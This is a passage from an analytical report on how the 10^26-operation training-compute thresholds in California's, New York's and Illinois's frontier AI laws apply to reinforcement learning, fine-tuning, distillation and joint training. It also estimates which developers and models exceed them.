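6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

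The largest Evo model was trained with about a forty-fifth of the threshold of 10^26 operations. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used smaller Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. This was a new ability for AI, and it appeared in models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

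However, it doesn't show that such a model could cause a catastrophe. The viruses can't infect people. The researchers also started from a well-understood natural virus, and they had a laboratory and the training to use it. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, but the weights are public, so someone could try to fine-tune the model on them.

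A DNA model produces sequences rather than instructions, so, unlike a chatbot, it would mostly help people who are already experts. Lowering the threshold wouldn't bring Evo 2 under either law, because it probably isn't a foundation model.

### Computing while answering

Using more computing when a model answers can greatly improve its results. When DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers per question from their distilled model with 7 billion parameters and took the most common one, its AIME score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, above the 79.8% that R1 scored with one answer per question. The extra answers did not increase the number of operations counted for the small model's training.

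They did require a lot of computing. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so 64 answers from the small model take around 12 times as many operations as one answer of the same length from R1. The method also works best when a question has a single right answer that many attempts can agree on. It would probably help less with planning a long laboratory procedure. In hacking, though, an attacker can try many approaches and see which one works.

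*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing rules based on training compute and finds that none imposes a duty because of computing at the time of use. It lists four ways to get frontier ability from a model below a training threshold, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos:

- Fine-tuning a smaller trained model.
- Reusing parts of existing models.
- Enlarging a model that someone has already trained.
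- Computing for longer when the model answers.

SB 53's cumulative count can include some uses of the first three, but not longer answering. *Beyond Training* still describes the training count as a useful way to identify models that may be highly capable, but calls for separate rules for what happens after training.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding a weighted logarithm of the training compute to a weighted logarithm of the compute used in answering. The sum would probably predict performance better than the training count does, but customers' choices would then affect a model's legal status.

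Letting models spend longer on their answers doesn't necessarily help small developers overtake large ones, since large developers can do it too. But it could easily make a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations more capable than one trained with more.

### How long the threshold separates leaders from followers

For general models, a fixed threshold can still identify the first ones with a new ability, as long as their developers used enough compute to cross it. How long it keeps them apart from cheaper equivalents depends on how far above the threshold they were:

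years = ln(operations ÷ 10^26) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

| Training compute of the first model | Factor of 3 | Factor of 6 | Factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 5 × 10^26 | 18 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 2.5 × 10^27 | 35 months | 22 months | 13 months |

When a model barely crosses the threshold, a developer can match it almost immediately with a model that stays below. The operation count in the last row is five times the one above it, which is about one year's growth for the largest models. If that growth continues, new abilities will tend to appear further above the fixed threshold of 10^26, and models below it will take longer to match them. But more models with familiar abilities will also cross the threshold.

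The observed lags are better evidence than the table because they include the effects of distillation and other ways that followers catch up. They are also mostly shorter, at about four months for general ability and four to seven for hacking. Earlier models from the developers of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro took a little over 4 × 10^24 operations, so those companies could use more than twenty times as many and remain below the threshold. On this evidence, the threshold distinguishes the first models with a new ability for roughly half a year, before models trained with fewer operations match them.

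A half-year delay before uncovered models catch up is useful in a law that mostly requires disclosure, because a company that reports honestly on a new hacking ability gives banks and hospitals some time to prepare before an uncovered model can do the same. California's yearly review is too slow to extend that time, since uncovered models may have caught up with another generation before the legislature acts on the review.

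A lower threshold would also cover older, less capable models. If the number of operations needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 6 each year, California would need a threshold of about 2.8 × 10^24 by 2027 to cover the equivalents of a 2025 model trained with 10^26. That threshold would cover GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. GPT-4 scores about 22 points below Kimi K2.5 on Epoch AI's index, although its training used more than three times as many operations. Any threshold low enough to cover Kimi K2.5 would therefore also cover GPT-4, so a law meant to reach later models that match earlier ones with less training would have to test what they can do.

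## How much later training adds, and how each text counts it

SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text add the compute used in later training to that of the original run. Later training used to add very little. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at about 1% of the original run, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the same ratio for most language models until around September 2024.

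If later training makes up a share *s* of the total, the smallest original run that it can bring up to the threshold is:

original run = (1 − s) × 10^26

If later training makes up 1% of a model's total compute, including it changes whether the model passes the 10^26-operation threshold only when the original run took between 9.9 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If later training makes up a third of the total, the lower end of that range falls to 6.7 × 10^25.

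### How large later training has become

The change came with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, developers found that tripling the compute for later training helped at least as much as tripling it for the original run, and cost far less. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for this training could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of the original run's compute, it would equal the original run's after eight months, so that rate couldn't last long.

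The best-known claim about a leading model's later training comes from *Grok 4* (2025), xAI's launch announcement. It says the company used its cluster of 200,000 chips to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with over ten times more compute than before. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that the comparison was with Grok 3's reinforcement learning. But xAI did not give the number of operations, and "pretraining scale" could refer to the number of chips, the time they ran or the operations they performed.

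These can differ a lot. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models called Thomson 1, uses the formula in the European Union's guidelines for its AI Act:

operations = chips × seconds × rated speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. It tends to be lower in reinforcement learning, where the model writes long attempts one token at a time. In a comparison of research and training spending, Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 15–35% for original runs and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. If Grok 4's two stages took equal chip time, reinforcement learning would account for a third of all operations at the midpoints of those ranges, and between 12.5% and 57% at the extremes.

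Even xAI's claim therefore leaves the share very uncertain. Epoch AI warns that its estimates for Grok 4 rest largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague". However, if its estimate of about 5 × 10^26 total operations is roughly right, the original run alone would exceed the threshold at any of these shares, so counting later training would not change Grok 4's status.

The firmest figure comes from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), in which developers measured their own work and reported that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 17% of the compute in their full pipeline. The share relevant to the laws could differ, because this figure covers a whole pipeline rather than one model, leaves out some of the computing used to generate data, and measures chip time rather than operations. If reinforcement learning ran at half the utilisation of the rest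 of the pipeline, it would account for about 9% of the operations.

For the reasoning models in that pipeline, producing attempts took most of the chip time in reinforcement learning. Whether those attempts count as training under SB 53 could therefore affect most of the compute that the cumulative count is meant to add.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studies how developers should divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, using a formula fitted to results from small models trained with different mixtures of the two. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. This suggests that the share should grow with the budget, but Llama 3.1 405B is about 600 times larger than the largest of these models, and nobody knows whether the trend continues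 that far.

Together, these figures suggest that reinforcement learning now often accounts for roughly a tenth to a third of a reasoning model's training operations. No developer of a leading closed model has published the numbers needed to check this range.

Models that score the attempts may add less. *Thomson* counts their hardware separately, as 32 Nvidia B200 chips running throughout each stage of reinforcement learning. At 20% utilisation, these chips would perform about 4 × 10^22 operations in a month, less than a thousandth of the threshold. A larger developer may use many more chips, but for a project like this one, it hardly matters whether SB 53 counts the scoring.

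### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it performed better on many useful tasks, such as coding. Before GPT-5, each new GPT model probably took more compute to train than the previous one.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on GPT-4.5's original run and $2 million on later training. With the new methods, OpenAI could get similar performance from a $20 million original run followed by the same $2 million of later training.

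According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because reinforcement learning needs a lot of experiments and suitable tasks, and the experiments take longer on a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, whose models had been better at coding. So OpenAI probably did as much later training as it could on a smaller model.

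The conclusion that GPT-5 used less computing is firmer than the explanation for it. Epoch AI says the exact numbers are uncertain, and the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data that varies with the test used. Epoch AI also inferred OpenAI's reasons. The comparison covers only the final training of each model. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop once experiments are included. The state laws probably wouldn't count those experiments either, since the operations used in them went into training other models.

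In Epoch AI's illustration, the total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million while performance stays about the same. Adding the later training barely changes either total, because the law counts an operation in reinforcement learning the same as one in the original run. The cumulative count prevents evasion, but it doesn't make the total a much better measure of what a model can do, which supports Heim and Koessler's objection to a combined total.

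Epoch AI expected the anomaly to be temporary. Once later training is a large part of the budget, a developer can't multiply it without multiplying the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI ran short of good data or suitable tasks for reinforcement learning.

### Four cases under the three definitions

The table shows how the definitions apply to four invented cases. SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE text share a column because their wording on these points is the same. "Disputed" marks a result that depends on how a court would read the text.

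The costs assume H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40% of their rated speed, or $1.4 million per 10^24 operations. The companies in cases A, B and C have trained no other frontier model. In case D, the same developer trained both models.

| Case | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, 2025 text | SB 53 and RAISE Act, 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. One developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning | Disputed: covered if the two stages are added together, but not if only "initial training" counts | Probably covered. Disputed: the cost test might include only the last stage | Covered, because the text adds the stages. Disputed only if producing attempts isn't training |
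| B. A startup adds 10^24 operations (about $1.4 million) to another company's open-weight model, trained with 3 × 10^26 | Startup not covered. Disputed: whether the original developer is responsible for the altered copy | Startup not covered, because it has spent far less than $100 million | Startup probably not covered, because its own computing is 1% of the threshold. Disputed |
| C. A firm adds 4 × 10^25 operations (about $56 million) to another company's model, trained with 2 × 10^26 | Firm covered, because it has passed both fine-tuning thresholds | Firm not covered, because it has spent less than $100 million | Firm probably not covered, because its own computing is 40% of the threshold. Disputed |
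| D. A large developer distils a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations into a student trained with 2 × 10^25 | Student not covered, because its own training is too small | Student covered if its abilities are "similar or equivalent" to the teacher's. Disputed | Student not covered, because its own training is too small |

#### Case A: one developer, two stages

In case A, the two training stages total 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither reaches 10^26 alone. Neither SB 1047 nor the 2025 RAISE text had a rule for adding the stages together. However, SB 1047 referred to "initial" training and the RAISE text did not, so under RAISE the state could have argued more strongly for counting both stages, based on the ordinary meaning of "trained using".

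New York's cost test would have been hard to apply because it counted only the "final training run". The cost would have exceeded the $100 million floor if that meant the original run ($112 million) or both stages ($154 million). If it meant only the last stage, the cost would have been $42 million and the act would not have covered the model.

SB 53 removes both problems, because it adds the stages and has no cost test. The remaining doubt is about the attempts. Producing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so if a developer produces *k* tokens of attempts for every token it trains on, the part of reinforcement learning that adjusts the weights is:

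6 ÷ (6 + 2k)

The developer in case A exceeds the threshold only if more than two thirds of its reinforcement learning counts. If only the adjustments count, *k* must be below 1.5, so a developer that discards more than a third of what the model writes would fall below the threshold. The better reading counts the attempts, but a company in this position would have a strong incentive to argue against it.

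#### Case B: a startup's light fine-tuning

On the most natural reading, the startup would not be the developer of a frontier model under any of the laws. The altered model is probably a frontier model under SB 53, because its training took 3.01 × 10^26 operations in total. But the startup performed only 10^24 of them, so it has no duties under SB 53 unless a court adopts the weaker reading and counts the original run towards the startup's own computing.

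SB 1047's column is uncertain because an apparent drafting error left copies fine-tuned for $10 million or less outside the bill's definition of a derivative.

Training with reinforcement learning could also have changed this result. At 5% utilisation, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the same number of operations would have taken eight times as many chip-hours and cost about $11 million. That is above the $10 million threshold, so the copy would have become a derivative.

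#### Case C: a firm's heavy fine-tuning

SB 1047 would have treated the firm in case C as the developer of a new covered model, because the firm started from a covered model and its later training would have passed the bill's thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

The text in AGORA defines fine-tuning as adjusting a covered model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". The firm's best counter-argument would have been that a model trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, and so is not exposed to additional data. This argument would have applied only to reinforcement learning, and it is weak because the tasks and the scores are both new to the model.

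Under SB 53, the same firm probably has no duties as a frontier developer. The finished model's total is 2.4 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold, but the firm's own contribution is too small. The same would be true of any addition below 10^26 operations, which could cost almost $140 million. The original developer still has its duties for the model it released, but it didn't make the new version and may never have tested it. Customers could therefore buy a more capable version of a frontier model without anyone having to publish a transparency report on it.

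This gap is bigger than the one in case B. There are good reasons not to regulate a startup that spends $1.4 million, and small changes usually leave most of the original developer's assessment valid. A firm that spends $56 million can afford to write a report, and that much training could substantially change what the model can do.

The firm could come under SB 53 in two ways. If it were already a frontier developer because of another model, it would have to publish a transparency report before or when it released this one. It could also become a frontier developer by training each new version from the previous one. If it used 4 × 10^25 operations for each version, the third would include 1.2 × 10^26 of the firm's own operations, which is enough to qualify. But if it started again from the original weights each time, each version would include only 4 × 10^25.

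The 2025 RAISE text would probably not have covered this firm either, because it applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on frontier models. But the cost depends on utilisation. At 10%, a plausible rate for reinforcement learning, 4 × 10^25 operations would cost about $225 million rather than $56 million, and the firm could have qualified as a large developer.

#### Case D: a distilled student

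Only the 2025 RAISE text covered the student in case D. Training the student would have cost about $28 million, well above the act's $5 million floor, and the developer had already spent far more than $100 million on the teacher. The main uncertainty is whether the student's abilities were close enough to the teacher's.

Epoch AI also asks, about measuring compute in general, whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data. Under SB 53, the smaller model's total probably does not include that compute.

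Counting only the operations that the teacher used to write the student's training text wouldn't change the result. If the teacher uses 400 billion parameters for each token, writing one token takes about 8 × 10^11 operations. The teacher would then have to write 100 trillion tokens to add the missing 8 × 10^25 operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on less than a sixth as many tokens.

### Cursor's models and Moonshot's weights

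The closest known real example is Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers. In March 2026, it released a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed this after users noticed references to Kimi.

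In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot confirmed the connection between Composer 2 and its model Kimi K2.5, and said that Cursor had access to the model through an authorised commercial partnership. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's research team compared several base models and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The team first continued pretraining the model, mostly on code, and then applied reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

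Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Cursor put its own share at 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, 5.8 × 10^24 operations, makes it possible to turn these shares into totals:

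| Model | Base model | Cursor's own training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |

These are rough estimates. Both shares are Cursor's own figures, and it isn't clear whether they measure operations, chip time or money. If they measure chip time and Cursor's training ran at half the utilisation of Moonshot's, Cursor added about 1.6 × 10^25 operations to Composer 2.5, half the amount in the table.

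Neither model is an example of case B or C, because both started from a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. On these estimates, the finished models are also below the threshold, so they aren't frontier models under SB 53 or the 2026 RAISE text. SB 1047 wouldn't have covered them either, since its fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered.

However, Composer 2.5 shows that case C is realistic. Cursor's estimated contribution is slightly above SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. If a company did the same amount of training on an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, SB 1047 would have made the company the developer of a new covered model, while SB 53 probably wouldn't make it a frontier developer.

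The additional training also seems to have improved the model noticeably. Composer 2 scored 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software in several programming languages, and Composer 2.5 scored 79.8%. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that both started from the same Kimi checkpoint, so the improvement came from Cursor's training rather than a better base. The Decoder reports that the newer model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on coding tests. These results show that a company can bring a specialised model close to the leaders without training a large model from scratch, although one of the tests is Cursor's own and good results in coding don't show that the model is equally strong in other fields.

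Cursor went back to Moonshot's weights to build Composer 2.5, so the operations it used to train Composer 2 probably don't count towards Composer 2.5's total. The firm in case C could stay below SB 53's threshold for several releases by doing the same.

VentureBeat notes that the most capable open models with permissive licences come disproportionately from Chinese laboratories, so other companies that want to build specialised products face the same choice as Cursor, which uses Chinese weights.

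### Training shared between companies

Cursor has since begun training models from scratch. In May 2026, it announced that it was training a much larger model with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using ten times more total compute. If that is relative to Composer 2.5, the total would be roughly 4 × 10^26 operations, and the result would clearly be a frontier model. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, according to Cursor (2026). Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* gives the price as $60 billion and identifies Grok 4.5, released in July, as the first model the two companies built together.

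Joint training makes it harder to say whose computing counts. When Cursor made its announcement in May, the two companies were still separate. SB 53's threshold depends on how much computing "the person" has used, but its list of definitions in AGORA doesn't define "person". Each company could try to count only its own contribution, but a partner that performed more than 10^26 operations would still be a frontier developer.

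New York's law is clearer. *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a person to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert", as did SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE text. Two companies that train a model together can therefore count as one person in New York, and the state can add up their computing. The definition would also help the state against a corporate group that divided a training run between two subsidiaries.

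It would be less useful in case C if the firm only downloaded the other company's weights, because the two wouldn't have acted together. A commercial licence like the one between Cursor and Moonshot makes the question slightly less clear-cut, but permission to use a finished model isn't the same as a joint plan to train one.

Now that SpaceX owns Cursor, the group's combined revenue determines whether any frontier developer in the group counts as large. But ownership doesn't combine their computing under SB 53. If Cursor remained a separate company and added 4 × 10^25 operations to a Grok model above the threshold, it could argue in California that its contribution was too small to make it a frontier developer. New York could reply that Cursor and the company that trained Grok were acting in concert.

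## Which models and developers exceed 10^26 operations

Grok 3 and Grok 4, which xAI released in February and July 2025, are the only models with fairly solid public estimates above 10^26 operations. Some newer closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have very probably passed the threshold too, but their developers haven't published the numbers that would confirm it. The companies the laws cover are easier to identify, because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts one training run that is large enough.

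### How outsiders estimate the total

Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, whose *Estimation* explains the methods. Epoch AI prefers to calculate operations from a model's parameters and training tokens, using the rule of thumb from the first section, because this method needs fewer assumptions. If the developer hasn't published those figures, Epoch AI uses the hardware formula from the previous section: chips × seconds × rated speed × utilisation. Large training runs usually reach 30–50% utilisation, so a wrong guess within that range changes the result by less than a factor of two. A wrong guess about the number of chips or the length of training can change it much more.

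For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours, at a cost of about $490 million. At 40% utilisation, that gives:

246,000,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26

The usual range of utilisation gives 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's total of about 5 × 10^26 implies 57% of the 16-bit rating, so either xAI did some of the training in a faster number format or one of the two estimates is slightly off. The discrepancy doesn't affect whether the total exceeds the legal threshold, because with that many chip-hours, average utilisation would have to be below about 12% for the total to fall under it. The chip-hours are the weaker part of the estimate, because Epoch AI inferred them from Grok 3's resources and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up.

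When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Its researchers plot scores against compute for models whose compute they know, then find the compute that would normally produce the unknown model's scores. When they tested this on models with known totals, their estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method overestimates compute for unusually efficient models. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

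Epoch AI doesn't use this fallback method for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much computing they do while answering. That excludes the leading models of 2026, which are reasoning models.

Epoch AI grades its training compute estimates by uncertainty. The 90% range is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. A confident estimate above 3 × 10^26 or below about 3.3 × 10^25 settles whether a model exceeds 10^26 operations. A speculative estimate would have to be above 3.1 × 10^27 or below 3.2 × 10^24, and few estimates for leading models are that high or low.

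Epoch AI's database also counts operations slightly differently from the laws. It includes the original training of any base model, as SB 53 probably does, but records fine-tuning in a separate column. If a model had a lot of later training, its legal total could therefore be higher than the main figure in the database.

### The published estimates

The table draws on Epoch AI's list of large models, compiled up to about mid-2025, with Grok 4 added. The list uses the grades "high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative", which seem to correspond to the three above.

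| Model | Date | Operations | Basis | Grade | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Chip-hours, scaled up from Grok 3 | Not on the list | Above |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements | High-precision | Above |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models | Speculative | Unclear |
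| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low-precision | Unclear |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Announced April 2025 | 5.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens, while still in training | High-precision | Probably below |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with other models | Speculative | Unclear |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Anthropic's remarks about cost | Low-precision | Below, according to Anthropic |
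| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Cluster details and benchmark scores | Low-precision | Probably below |

Epoch AI's central estimate for Claude Opus 4 is above the threshold, but its likely range, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, extends below it. Epoch reasons that Opus 4 is larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and so almost certainly took more training compute, which is better evidence for how the two models rank than for a specific figure.

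The list's figure for GPT-4.5 looks too low, and the model could easily be above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI later argued that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, yet its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, slightly more than the list's figure for GPT-4.5. If the argument is right, at least one of those numbers must be wrong. In its note on Opus 4, Epoch AI also groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model, although the list's figure for Grok 3 is seven times higher.

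Anthropic has made one of the few direct statements by a developer about this threshold. It told Ethan Mollick, a business professor, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", according to a passage by Mollick that Willison quoted. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, which suggests it expected to cross the threshold but doesn't show which model did.

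### Closed models of 2026

In late September 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It was already the largest a year earlier, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) whether anyone would train a model with 10^27 operations before June 2027. If the largest runs had kept growing about fivefold a year, the largest one of mid-2026 would have taken roughly 2.5 × 10^27 operations. Developers are more likely to have stopped releasing enough information for outsiders to estimate training compute than to have stopped building bigger models.

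Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. It cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier larger than the Opus models. If Opus 4 was near the 10^26 threshold in 2025, a larger model a year later was probably above it, but this inference relies on the leak and a speculative estimate for Opus 4.

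The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is slightly better. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on 100,000 chips in Abilene, Texas, for 90 to 120 days. The article doesn't give an operation count or specify the type of chip used for Astra, so the table covers two possible types.

| Assumption | H100 chips | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days at 30% utilisation | 2.3 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 |
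| 120 days at 50% utilisation | 5.1 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |

All four results are above the threshold. Reinforcement learning runs at lower utilisation, but the average over 90 days would have to fall below 13% on H100s, or 6% on B200s, to bring the total under 10^26 operations. The estimate's main weakness is its source, a report that doesn't attribute the duration to OpenAI. If the chip count and duration are roughly right, Astra is a frontier model under both laws.

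For the other closed models, the best evidence is how much computing capacity their developers have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents. The last column shows how long each developer would need to perform 10^26 operations using a tenth of its chips at 40% utilisation.

| Developer | Capacity in H100s (median estimate) | Days to reach 10^26 with a tenth of it |
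|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 17 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 18 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 25 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 29 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 48 |

A single data centre can also have enough computing capacity for a large training run. Jaeho Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. By Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, that is over 4 × 10^26 operations.

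A company that can train a model with more than 10^26 operations may decide not to. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s, a tenth of which could have performed 10^26 operations in 76 days. It then released GPT-5, which may have been below the threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that developers have been spending heavily on experiments to find the best training methods before they commit to a long, expensive run. Those experiments use many chips without producing a large model.

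At least one leading developer besides SpaceXAI has probably trained a model above 10^26 operations by now, but nobody outside the companies can make a complete list. A developer's smaller models need to be assessed separately, because they could fall outside the laws even if the developer is plainly covered. For example, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below even 10^25.

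### Open-weight models of 2026

Leading open-weight models are easier to place, because some of their developers publish both numbers that the rule of thumb needs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then continued with about 15 trillion more:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.05 × 10^13) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24

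This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10^24. The Chinese company Z.ai reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens for its GLM-5, released in February 2026:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2.85 × 10^13) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24

Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 each used about a fifteenth of the threshold or less. These figures exclude reinforcement learning, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act would count. To reach 10^26 operations, reinforcement learning would have to use about 16 times as many operations as the original training for Kimi K2.5, and about 14 times as many for GLM-5. By comparison, Cursor says it did 85% of Composer 2.5's training itself, which is less than six times the base model's share.

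These calculations don't show whether later open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, exceed 10^26 operations. But a model with 60 billion active parameters would need about 280 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold in its original training run, nearly ten times as many as GLM-5 used. A developer is more likely to cross it by activating many more parameters for each token, which would also make the model more expensive to run.

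### Developers by tier

The table sorts the main developers by how likely it is that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover them.

| Likely status | Developers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | SpaceXAI | Grok 3 and Grok 4 have public estimates well above the threshold |
| Almost certainly a large frontier developer | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Very large computing capacity; Astra's reported chip-hours and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 |
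| Probably a large frontier developer | Meta | Large capacity, but no published estimate above the threshold |
| Enough revenue, but no known model above the threshold | Microsoft, Nvidia, ByteDance | Epoch AI searched their releases up to mid-2025 and found none |
| Probably not a frontier developer | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Mistral | The models with usable figures are far below the threshold |
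| Unknown | Safe Superintelligence and similar start-ups | Enough money for a qualifying run, but little public information |

The first five companies clearly meet the revenue test, so the operation threshold is the only part of the definition that could be in doubt for them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta each take in more than $100 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic each had several billion dollars of revenue in 2025. SpaceXAI's own sales are smaller, but it belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue from rocket launches and satellite internet also counts.

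A company's own publications can also show whether it considers itself covered. SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and Anthropic published one specifically for SB 53 in December 2025. That is better evidence than a general safety policy, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had voluntary policies before the law existed. A transparency report is even weaker evidence, since developers often publish similar documents for models of any size and the law doesn't require the report to include an operation count.

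Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulates large frontier developers. It uses the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly also counts later training toward the threshold in the same way.

New York should soon publish the first official list of large frontier developers. Section 1428 of its General Business Law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, requires the state to name those that have filed disclosure statements. That duty begins on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for registering. Until then, press reports are a poor substitute. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety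 Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company. The two names are a sensible inference from the law's definition.

The published list will leave out frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, who don't have to file. A large company might also be missing because it thinks it is below the threshold or because it hasn't filed. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs. A year of daily fines would total $365,000, too little to worry a company of this size, although other penalties under the act may also apply.

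### Chinese laboratories, Mistral and start-ups

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in California, New York or Illinois, so companies based abroad aren't exempt. Chinese laboratories with public estimates aren't covered because their models are estimated to have used fewer than 10^26 operations. The highest figure for a Chinese model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list is 3.6 × 10^25, for Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus. Epoch AI derived it from benchmark scores, so it may be too high, as the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was. ByteDance's Doubao-pro took about 2.5 × 10^25, an estimate based on its parameters and data.

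If ByteDance crossed the threshold, revenue from its video apps would put it in the top tier, while an independent Chinese laboratory with small sales would have only the basic duties. Enforcing either set of duties would be harder against a company with no American office, particularly if it had only released weights for download.

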